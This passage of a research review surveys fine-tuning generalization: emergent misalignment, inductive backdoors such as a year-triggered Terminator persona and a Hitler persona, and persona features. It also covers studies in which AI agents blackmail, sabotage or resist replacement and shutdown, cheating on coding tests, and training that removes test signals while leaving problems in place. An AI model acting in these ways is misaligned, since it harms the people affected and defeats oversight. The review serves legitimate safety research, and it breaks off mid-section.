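In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples. Each question asked for a species of bird, and each answer was a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. After three passes through the examples, the model answered unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. Its answers included the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and 38 as the number of US states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. Unlike a model pretrained only on old texts, it presumably still had its modern knowledge but had stopped using it.

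Other narrow training sets had similar effects. A model trained to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. One trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Some of these experiments also worked on several open models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1.

The most alarming set contained 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless, and none was unique to him. The trained model still took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning it acted against its developers' intentions on subjects well outside the set. With such a persona, a model can answer questions that Hitler never addressed, but nobody can check whether he would have given the same answers.

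A related experiment used the Terminator, a robot that is murderous in the first film and protective in the sequels. Betley and colleagues trained a model only on the protective robot's goals. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous robot's goals, although no training example had mentioned that year. Something similar could happen with a human exemplar. If a developer trained a model only on what a statesman wrote in his wise old age, a question that mentions an earlier year could bring out what the base model knows about his youth.

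### Inferring an author

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out an explanation that many researchers had discussed before them. It goes roughly as follows:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and characters, which requires some grasp of what each would say.
2. Later training gets it to answer as one of these characters, the helpful assistant.
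3. Fine-tuning on an unusual answer is evidence about that character. It strengthens the traits of people who would give such an answer and weakens the others.
4. Asked about something else, the model answers as a character with those traits would.

Betley and colleagues put the bird experiment in terms of probability. If $D$ is the set of examples and $h$ is a hypothesis about who is answering, then

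$$P(h \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid h)\, P(h)$$

Suppose a modern assistant would give an outdated bird name one time in ten and a nineteenth-century speaker nine times in ten. Each outdated name favours the nineteenth-century speaker by 9 to 1, so 208 of them favour that speaker by $9^{208}$ to 1, or about $10^{198}$ to 1. That makes the nineteenth-century speaker far more likely, however plausible the modern assistant was at the start.

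But the examples fit another hypothesis equally well: a modern assistant who talks like a Victorian only when asked about birds. Both hypotheses give the examples the same probability, $P(D \mid h)$, so the choice depends on the prior, $P(h)$, which reflects what the model learned before it was trained on these examples. Pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers, but probably nobody who talks like one only about birds. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact, and they have no general theory that predicts how a new set of examples will affect a model.

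If the explanation is right, copying an obscure person may work better on topics he wrote about than on others. The physician's letters might distinguish him from other doctors on the matters they discuss. But they don't discuss embryos, so on that topic the model would have to rely on what it has learned about people like him, and far more of that concerns eighteenth-century doctors in general than this one. Hitler's persona may have been easy to evoke because pretraining text contains so much about him.

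Some of the best evidence for the explanation comes from experiments that change the questions in the training data but keep the answers. Training a model to write insecure code can make it say that it wants to harm people. The same code no longer has this broad effect if the user's request asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues point out that writing insecure code on request is a sign of obedience rather than the malice suggested by writing it unasked.

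### Persona features

The spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task like this is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines what changes inside a model when it happens. The researchers prepared 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then tested the models with 44 prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour. Models trained on wrong answers became misaligned whatever the subject, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

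Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", each of which tends to be active on a certain kind of text. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text, so that it would pick up concepts the model had before it became an assistant. They searched the 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on wrong answers and that also affected behaviour.

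One feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. This is good evidence for the inferred-author account, because the feature existed before the fine-tuning, is associated with a type of speaker, and has a causal effect on behaviour.

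But the models follow the example of more than one kind of author. Several of the other influential features concern sarcasm or satire, and obviously wrong answers activated some of these more than subtly wrong ones did. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors. No trained model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any single feature.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with RL, without any examples of bad answers. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning traces. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the models probably drew the persona from what they had learned in earlier training.

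### Distance from the examples

The strongest evidence against the persona account comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They tested 12 combinations of model and harmful training set, asking each trained model 822 varied questions. For each question, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training questions. The further away a question was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest.

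The form of the examples also mattered. Bad medical advice caused much less misalignment when it was rewritten as computer code with the same content. Across all the rewritten sets, the code version was on average about half as effective at causing misalignment as the advice version. The persona account does not easily explain this, since someone who gives dangerous medical advice seems equally malicious in either format.

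Li and colleagues then compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models whose prompt either told them to be evil or showed them eight evil answers. If fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona, the three should behave alike. These are the correlations between a question's distance from the insecure-code examples and how harmful the answer was:

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Olmo 3.1 | Gemma 3 |
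|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Prompt to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

Only fine-tuning gives the same pattern in every model. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona, and the contrast is clear in most of these models. In Olmo, though, telling the model to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The average over the four models (−0.08) doesn't show this exception.

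The results do rule out a complete switch to one evil character. They fit more easily with Betley and colleagues' looser account, in which a "persona" can be a collection of behaviours and characters that share one assumption. A model might also apply what it has inferred about an author more confidently to questions like the ones that author answered. But nobody used the persona account to predict the effect of distance. Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of unhuman behaviour, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and suggest that the model is trying to play a character and failing. That may be true, but it makes the account hard to refute.

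When a model is trained to copy an exemplar, the distance between a new question and the training examples may matter more than the dispute over personas. If good influences fade with distance in the same way as harmful ones, training on the physician's letters will affect the model's answers about fevers more than its answers about embryos, which matter most here.

### Which characters a model follows

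A training set can also contain several people who behave differently. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested which of them a model copies, using short stories in which one person helps another. The helper was friendly in half of the stories and dismissive in the other half. When told not to do something, friendly helpers began talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows; a second version of the set swapped the topics. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 such stories and then told it not to do something in an ordinary chat. It copied the friendly helpers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive helpers' habit about 10%. A prompt that made the model dismissive reversed the preference, so it had learned both habits and associated each with a type of person.

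The stories could also pass on a trait that no character put into words. In one set, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language hinted that they disliked the work. Kimi-K2.6 then chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 66% after stories whose helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets and 43% after neutral stories.

These results don't fit neatly with the idea that a model's behavior depends on who would have written its answers, since writing a story about a rude man is little evidence that the writer is rude. *Story Imprinting* suggests a possible conflict with the persona selection model because the assistant took on traits of human characters it was only describing.

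In another experiment, the stories were identical except for the name of a university on things like the helper's cup or sweatshirt. GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of other helpers 21.7% of the time. It also moved towards the moral views of the elite characters. It put future generations first in 54.8% of its answers to open questions when those characters argued for doing so, and in 21.1% when they argued for putting people alive today first.

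The control set in that experiment assigned universities to the two views at random, so it should have favoured neither. But when the model had to choose between charities, training on this set raised its preference for the future-focused one from 16.3% to 69.2%.

This gives Leong another reason to keep his advisers separate. A single model trained on all the wise people might mostly copy those who resemble a polite modern assistant, even if a blunt eighteenth-century physician had better judgement.

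### Whether good examples spread too

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of the small model Mistral-7B that had been trained to help with anything. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were responses to harmful requests of a single kind, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had revised those responses to fit one of four outlooks. Three were ethical theories, concerned with consequences, duties or virtues, and the fourth was that an AI should be subordinate to humans.

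Every version became much safer across many kinds of harmful request. Even the worst gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often. A general habit of refusing could explain that, so Del Pinal and colleagues also asked whether the models agreed with 360 statements, a quarter of them on each outlook. Models trained on the consequence-based examples came to agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and the duty-based examples had the opposite effect. The virtue-based result is weaker evidence because the starting model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The subordinate outlook carried over least clearly. Still, examples about harassment or crime shifted what a model said about ethics in general, and the case for training on exemplars depends on this kind of generalization.

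The largest experiment in training models for good conduct used reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence about imitation. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, devoted 5% of an OpenAI model's training to conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. On 44 of 53 outside tests, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. When the conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Training on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness gave no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The gains therefore depended on which answers the training rewarded, not just on the situations it covered.

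The trained model also refused more often on the alignment tests, in 23.9% of cases versus 13.2% for the comparison model. But it usually scored higher even when both models answered.

It is less clear whether good examples generalize as readily as bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo the misalignment caused by 6,000 examples of insecure code. Correct health advice almost undid it too, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. These results may not show an advantage for good examples, because GPT-4o was well behaved before it was trained on insecure code, and returning a model to its old character may be easier than giving it a new one.

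Bad examples can do damage even when good ones outnumber them. Training on health advice in which a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong was enough to cause misalignment, although for code it took three quarters. The inferred-author account might explain why bad examples can outweigh good ones. Suppose a trustworthy adviser gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers and a malicious one once in four. A dangerous answer then raises the odds that the adviser is malicious by a factor of 250, while a sound answer raises the odds that the adviser is trustworthy by a factor of only about 1.3.

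None of these experiments trains a neutral model on equal numbers of good and bad examples. "Good" in them also mostly means honest, careful or unwilling to help with harm, and models have already learned many characters like that. The experiments don't show whether one person's unusual good judgement would generalise as easily.

### How common and how predictable the effects are

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen training sets with surprising effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 more. Each contains about 150 questions and answers and makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as acting distressed, resisting shutdown or talking as if it lived in the nineteenth century. One set contains only everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress,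 yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

The search used a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the sets had the same effect on all five of the other models Ye and colleagues tried. For the nineteenth-century persona, the figure was 85%. The effects therefore come largely from the data. But they are often weak, and some disappear when the same model is trained on the same set again.

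Ye and colleagues were looking for such sets, so their number doesn't show how often an ordinary set has a side effect. Side effects can also happen by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a set of business examples used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that turned out, after the model's release, to have made it less honest.

People were poor at predicting the effects. Ye and colleagues showed sets to machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each set would cause. In 63% of cases, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the set caused. Random guessing would have been right in 50% of cases, because many sets cause several of the behaviours.

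The best AI model scored 86%, but this overstates how perceptive it was. It named the behaviour the search targeted only 57% of the time. Otherwise, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the sets happened to cause.

### Checking a whole set

Reviewers normally read training examples one at a time and remove the bad ones, but the Hitler experiment shows how this can fail. Suppose that each of the 90 facts is only twice as likely to be true of Hitler as of some other person, and that the facts are independent. No single fact would worry a reviewer, but together they are $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$, times as likely to be true of Hitler as of the other person.

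An editor of the physician's letters could unintentionally create a false impression in the same way, by leaving out the letters in which he changes his mind, because the treatments he first recommended were harmful. The remaining letters would all be sound, but he would seem never to have been wrong, and a model trained on them might become overconfident about subjects he knew nothing about. Old names for diseases could have the same effect as old names for birds. Putting the letters into modern English would remove that clue, which helps a developer who wants advice that uses present-day medicine but not one who wants to know what the physician would have said in 1760.

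OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of work on persona features, suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. For an edited archive, a reviewer would have to ask this about the whole selection, ideally without knowing who the writer was, and then compare the answer with what historians know about the man who wrote it.

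Measuring the model's internal features can also help. In Wang and colleagues' mixed sets, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before their tests showed any misbehaviour. But a developer has to know which features to watch, and no one has identified a feature for misplaced confidence about embryos. The more direct check is to train the model, ask it about subjects the letters never mention, and compare its answers with those of a copy trained on letters by other doctors of the period. Some side effects appear in some training runs but not others, so the developer would have to repeat the check on the version people will use.

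## Experiments that add reasons to the examples

If the physician's letters recorded only what he prescribed, many principles would fit them. If he also explained a prescription, his explanation would rule out some of those principles. Several AI companies have tested whether such explanations help a model behave well in situations unlike its examples. These experiments test the model's own conduct, such as whether it will blackmail someone, which is very different from asking it what a wise person would say about embryos.

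### Right conduct with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of how AI agents (models that act through tools such as email) behave in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, an agent reads a company's emails and learns that the man who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Models from across the industry, including Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out.

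They blame Claude 4's training in good conduct, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary conversations with no examples of Claude using tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of which probably came from science fiction. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

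The team first tried training on examples that resembled the test. They had Claude invent situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these and tested it on three scenarios, about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, although every training example showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation.

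They then gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote the examples, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training, so the model being trained saw only the resulting transcripts. They again kept only transcripts in which the AI did not cheat. The new transcripts more often discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas the AI in the old ones might ignore the chance to cheat. With the best instruction, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

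One explanation is that a model infers what kind of author would write its examples, and it can learn much more about that author from a stated reason than from an act alone. Someone who ignores a bribe, for example, might be honest, afraid of getting caught, or unaware of the offer.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, though, because the best instruction also told Claude to be transparent, to work within established rules and to leave final decisions to humans. The examples probably stated these commitments more often, and the model may have learned them as rules without learning much from the arguments for them.

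### Advice to people facing dilemmas

The most efficient training set looked much less like the test. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks how much of the network an automated defence system should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, because the choice depends on details of the grid that it doesn't know, and because the people responsible for the service should decide. It suggests letting the system take easily reversed measures immediately and requiring approval for riskier ones.

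Kutasov and colleagues made this set in six steps, using their constitution for Claude, a long document that describes how it should think and behave:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different questions can address.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem where a fair amount is at stake, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
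4. Have Claude review the message and improve it, for example by removing background that a real user would leave out.
5. Generate an answer, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit it as well as possible.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Training on examples that resembled the test achieved the same only when the team used the improved answers and about 85 million tokens, 28 times as many.

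Leaving out step 4 made little difference, and misbehaviour was 2%. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, close to the 22% of the model without any of this training. So training on answers that Claude wrote under instructions to follow the constitution barely helped unless Claude had also revised them. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the action it supports. But revising an answer can change the advice as well as the reasons for it, and they report no version in which Claude revised only the reasons.

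Researchers at Google DeepMind also found the rewriting important. Their *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on similar advice, which a larger Gemini model wrote and revised to fit a list of good traits. The trained model improved on all four of their tests of conduct, two of which involved using tools. The researchers recommend that developers on a small budget save their best model for the critique and rewriting.

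They also found a risk in making examples from a list of traits. They wrote examples of the model asking for clarification when a request was vague, and after training on them it began asking for clarification about questions like "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but none showed the model when a question needed no clarification.

### Passing the test and behaving well elsewhere

Anthropic also runs a broad automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on examples resembling the three scenarios improved results on those scenarios but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall on the audit of all the models compared, including the one trained on the 85-million-token set. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly for a test can remove the sign of a problem while leaving most of the problem in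 place.

One of Anthropic's released models fits this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment on Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

The likely reason is that a model can get all the test-like examples right by learning a narrow rule, which is to do nothing unusual when a strong goal and a tempting secret appear together. That rule doesn't help it advise someone about copyright or power grids. The variety of the advice may therefore have helped as much as its reasoning. In a separate experiment with RL, the team added descriptions of tools to ordinary conversations and made the instructions more varied. The model's behaviour in the three scenarios improved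 faster, even though the tools were of no use for the task.

A developer could make the same mistake with the physician by withholding his letter on inoculation as a test, then adjusting the training set until the model's answer matches the letter. The match would then be weak evidence of how well the model handles gene editing, and the developer may not have a second letter of that kind to test with.

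### The same demonstrations with different lessons

Reasons can also come before the demonstrations. In document training, developers train a model on articles or stories about how it should behave, written in the same form as its pretraining text. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Model Spec Midtraining* to control what a model learns from demonstrations that more than one principle could explain.

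Their simplest experiment used demonstrations that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. The team wrote two guiding documents, one justifying the preferences by affordability and the other by loyalty to America. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on articles discussing the first document and another copy on articles discussing the second. They then applied SFT to both copies, using the same cheese demonstrations.

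The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies that read the articles but did not train on the cheese demonstrations showed the values less strongly. This fits the inferred-author account, because the articles had changed which value the model treated as plausible before it trained on the demonstrations.

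Li and colleagues then used a guiding document on how an AI should regard its own replacement. It explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They tested two Qwen models as email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to do harm to prevent it. These are the rates of misbehaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
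|---|---|---|
| Neither articles nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Articles, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations were short conversations, so the improvement carried over to a very different format. But the guiding document and the test were both about self-preservation, so the improvement didn't have to carry over to a new subject.

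The articles also mattered less when demonstrations were plentiful. As the number of demonstrations rose towards 80,000, Qwen3 reached almost zero misbehaviour from demonstrations with reasoning traces, without the articles. With smaller sets, training without the articles needed about ten times as many demonstrations to match the combined training. Explanations might therefore make up for some of the missing examples in a small archive.

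### Whether the reasons themselves help

To separate the effect of reasons from that of rules, Li and colleagues wrote three guiding documents with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into many more detailed rules. The last two were equally long, and both led to less misbehaviour than the rules alone, so part of the benefit may come from saying more about what the rules mean.

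The explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing how often the models reinterpreted a rule to excuse a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no such benefit. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three documents that also shared five rules. The first gave no reasons for the rules, the second said that they apply because the document assigns them, and the third derived four of them from the fifth, a commitment to America. The resulting models differed little on tests of misbehaviour, honesty and ability, both before and after RL that rewarded breaking the rules.

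The team trained only one model on each document, so they could have missed a modest difference. The reasons were also odd. The model was to avoid serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which has little to do with why harming people is wrong. Khursheed and colleagues therefore show that attaching some reason to a rule is not enough, but their experiment is a poor test of whether good reasons help.

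There is better evidence that the ethical content of the examples matters, not just their form. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had Claude write about 18,000 pieces of advice and fiction based on Claude's constitution, and about as many based on a handbook for careful work that contained nothing about values. They then trained small open models on each set. The constitution set made the models better at resisting attempts to get harmful answers, even though it contained no harmful requests. The handbook set made them worse at this. But the constitution set contained both principles and reasons, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

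### Effects that faded

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested document training on a larger scale. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of articles and stories about AIs that face a risky choice and choose well. Each article or story explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The test questions described a risky choice and offered two options.

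Adding the text reduced how often the base model picked the bad option from 45% to 9%. On textbook questions, for which the team had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the added text picked the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without it.

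These results look stronger than they are. Random guessing would pick the bad option half the time, so the ordinary base model's 45% suggests that it had learned little about what an AI should do. The team also generated the documents from many of the test questions, with an average of about 2,800 good examples for each.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up published by a team at OpenAI in March 2026, used a more capable model, the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The team trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second on as many documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no training in safe conduct.

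On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good AIs and the copy trained on bad AIs usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on bad AIs even did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When the three copies acted as agents, their average scores were about the same.

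OpenAI suggests that reading about either kind of AI may make good conduct more salient to a model. If so, which kind the documents described made little difference outside the two-option questions.

### What could explain the disagreement

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Documents | Later training | Model | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Articles about Claude's constitution, and stories | General or good-conduct examples, then RL for harmlessness | Small Claude model | Agent scenarios, questions about values, broad audit |
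| Li and colleagues | Articles about a guiding document | Demonstrations that follow the document | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Email agent facing replacement |
| Google DeepMind | Articles about Gemini's good traits | Conversations that show the traits | Gemini 3 Flash | Long conversations and agent tasks |
| Tice and colleagues | Articles and stories about AIs facing risky choices | SFT and preference tuning, with some safety examples | 6.9 billion parameters | Two-option questions |
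| OpenAI | Part of the same collection | SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning | Size of o4-mini | Two-option questions, realistic chats, agent tasks |

OpenAI's results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues less than they seem to. OpenAI reused Tice and colleagues' documents, found the same ranking on Tice and colleagues' questions, and started from a model that already answered most of those questions well. OpenAI's disappointing results came from tests that Tice and colleagues had not run. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding about 500 million tokens late in training, not much more than OpenAI used.

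OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. The documents OpenAI used do explain the AIs' choices, so a lack of reasons can't account for the difference. The choice of character might matter, since Anthropic's articles are about Claude, the character that the model will later play, while OpenAI's documents are about invented AIs such as a monitor called Astra. But Anthropic also got good results from stories about other AIs. Adding about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary difficult conversations, reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that fiction did much worse than their targeted documents. They suggest that stories spend too many words on plot, or that the small models they used couldn't apply the lessons of everyday fiction to high-stakes choices. Anthropic's stories also described how the AI reached its decisions,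 which may have helped.

Later training seems the most likely explanation. Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on four versions of a small Claude model, three of them already trained on the constitution documents, using tasks that rewarded harmless conduct. Those three kept their advantage, and the researchers judge that the documents and RL worked better together. But that RL trained the model toward the same conduct as the documents. OpenAI's RL rewarded correct mathematics and code, and it provided no examples of good conduct for the documents to reinforce. Li and colleagues found that articles alone did much less than articles combined with demonstrations.

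Still, training on articles and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one of Anthropic's experiments, even though the only later training was on general conversations. Anthropic measured this before any RL. Blackmail is also one of the few tests that both companies used, and OpenAI's copy trained on well-behaved AIs did better on it than the other two copies. The two companies may therefore disagree mainly about tests that only one of them ran. To settle this, someone would need to put a model trained on the constitution documents through OpenAI's later training and give it both companies' tests, but nobody has published that experiment.

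### How easily later training overrides the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied the later training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter that shares out the work fairly or by the lowest price. They trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter and the price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 2% of the demonstrations with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, the figure fell to 13%.

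This is less surprising than it sounds. Those 164 demonstrations were a small percentage of the set, but they were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, and all of them favoured price. As with the facts about Hitler, even if each one was weak evidence, together they would outweigh almost any prior belief.

The results on missing demonstrations are more worrying for the use of exemplars. When the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read nothing about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed these two rules in use. A description of how someone reasons may therefore be a weak substitute for examples of their reasoning.

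The type of training mattered too. In another Gemma model, the articles increased charter-following by 34% when the team then used SFT on the ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8% when it used RL without reasoning traces. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) suggests another limit. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests during RL can become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to defend this view, even in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it still became misaligned, and more so than a model not trained on the documents. When other documents linked cheating to ethical views that the model didn't already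 associate with it, the model adopted those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association fairly predictably but don't easily override an existing one.

This might explain some of the disagreement, since a model has few old associations to overcome with affordable cheese or the charter of an invented shipping world. It would also matter for the physician. Articles could probably teach a model something new about him, such as whose reports he trusted. They might be less able to make it present bleeding as a sensible treatment, because nearly all the pretraining text on the subject contradicts that.

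In several of these experiments, the models could describe the right principles without acting on them. Google DeepMind's team spent many weeks on document training before it worked, and their early models could recall the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Baines and colleagues found that their model endorsed the charter about as often after the 2% change as before it. A developer therefore has to check the physician's model by having it apply his principles to a case, because asking it to explain them isn't enough.

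### Examples that models wrote

In the main experiments, models wrote the examples to meet standards that people had written. Claude wrote the advice and revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, and a Gemini model did the same with Google DeepMind's list of traits. None of the experiments trained a model on the recorded reasoning of a particular human thinker.

The results therefore don't show that a person's letters or essays would work as well. In mathematics, models generally learned more from traces written by other models than from human ones, and the same could be true of ethical reasoning. The writers in these experiments could also produce any number of examples on any subject, whereas the physician left a fixed number of letters, few of which explain a hard decision in full.

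His letters would probably also lack what mattered most for Anthropic's advice, a written standard. Step 6 was possible because Claude could compare each answer with one. A developer could try to extract a similar standard from the letters, then have a model write advice in the physician's name and revise it to match. That might work well for fevers. But the standard wouldn't cover embryos, so the model would rely on its own views or the developer's. Even if the resulting advice were excellent, there would be little reason to attribute it to the physician.

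The tests are also easier than the task Leong has in mind for his advisers. Blackmail, sabotage and framing an innocent person are wrong by almost anyone's standards, but a laboratory would pick a wise person to help with questions decent people disagree about.

The experiments give a reason to prefer examples from people who explained their decisions over examples from people who were right but didn't explain why. Historians could also supply missing explanations. The physician's letters fit both "trust people you know" and "trust Edinburgh", and a historian's articles on why he trusted his Edinburgh colleagues could steer a model towards the first rule, much as the articles about affordability did for cheese. But the articles about America also worked with the same demonstrations, so a historian who misread the physician could just as easily teach the model the wrong rule. The best protection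 would be a few more letters in which he trusts a friend from London or doubts a stranger from Edinburgh.

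## Models trained only on historical texts

Nearly all the models described so far learned from the modern web before anyone trained them on chosen examples, so their good answers on new subjects may owe more to the web than to the examples. Historical language models avoid this problem because their developers pretrain them only on texts written before a fixed date. Anything that happened or was invented later is new to them, so researchers can ask them questions from a later period and check some of the answers against what happened.

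These models provide evidence about how far a model can apply what it learned from one body of text to things none of its writers had encountered. That question is more basic than whether choosing a good exemplar helps, which these models can't show because they imitate everyone whose writing survives from a period, wise or foolish.

All of this depends on keeping later text out of the training data. It is hard to prevent later knowledge from slipping into such a model, a problem researchers call temporal leakage.

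### talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. When Levine and colleagues released talkie in April, it was the largest model of its kind they knew of, and they hoped to release one comparable to GPT-3 that summer. In mid-September, the announcement still listed the larger model as a plan, and no such model seems to have come out since.

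They also trained a second model on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation as talkie. Comparing the two gives some idea of which abilities depend on modern text.

One of their tests measures how surprising a model finds a piece of text, in bits per byte:

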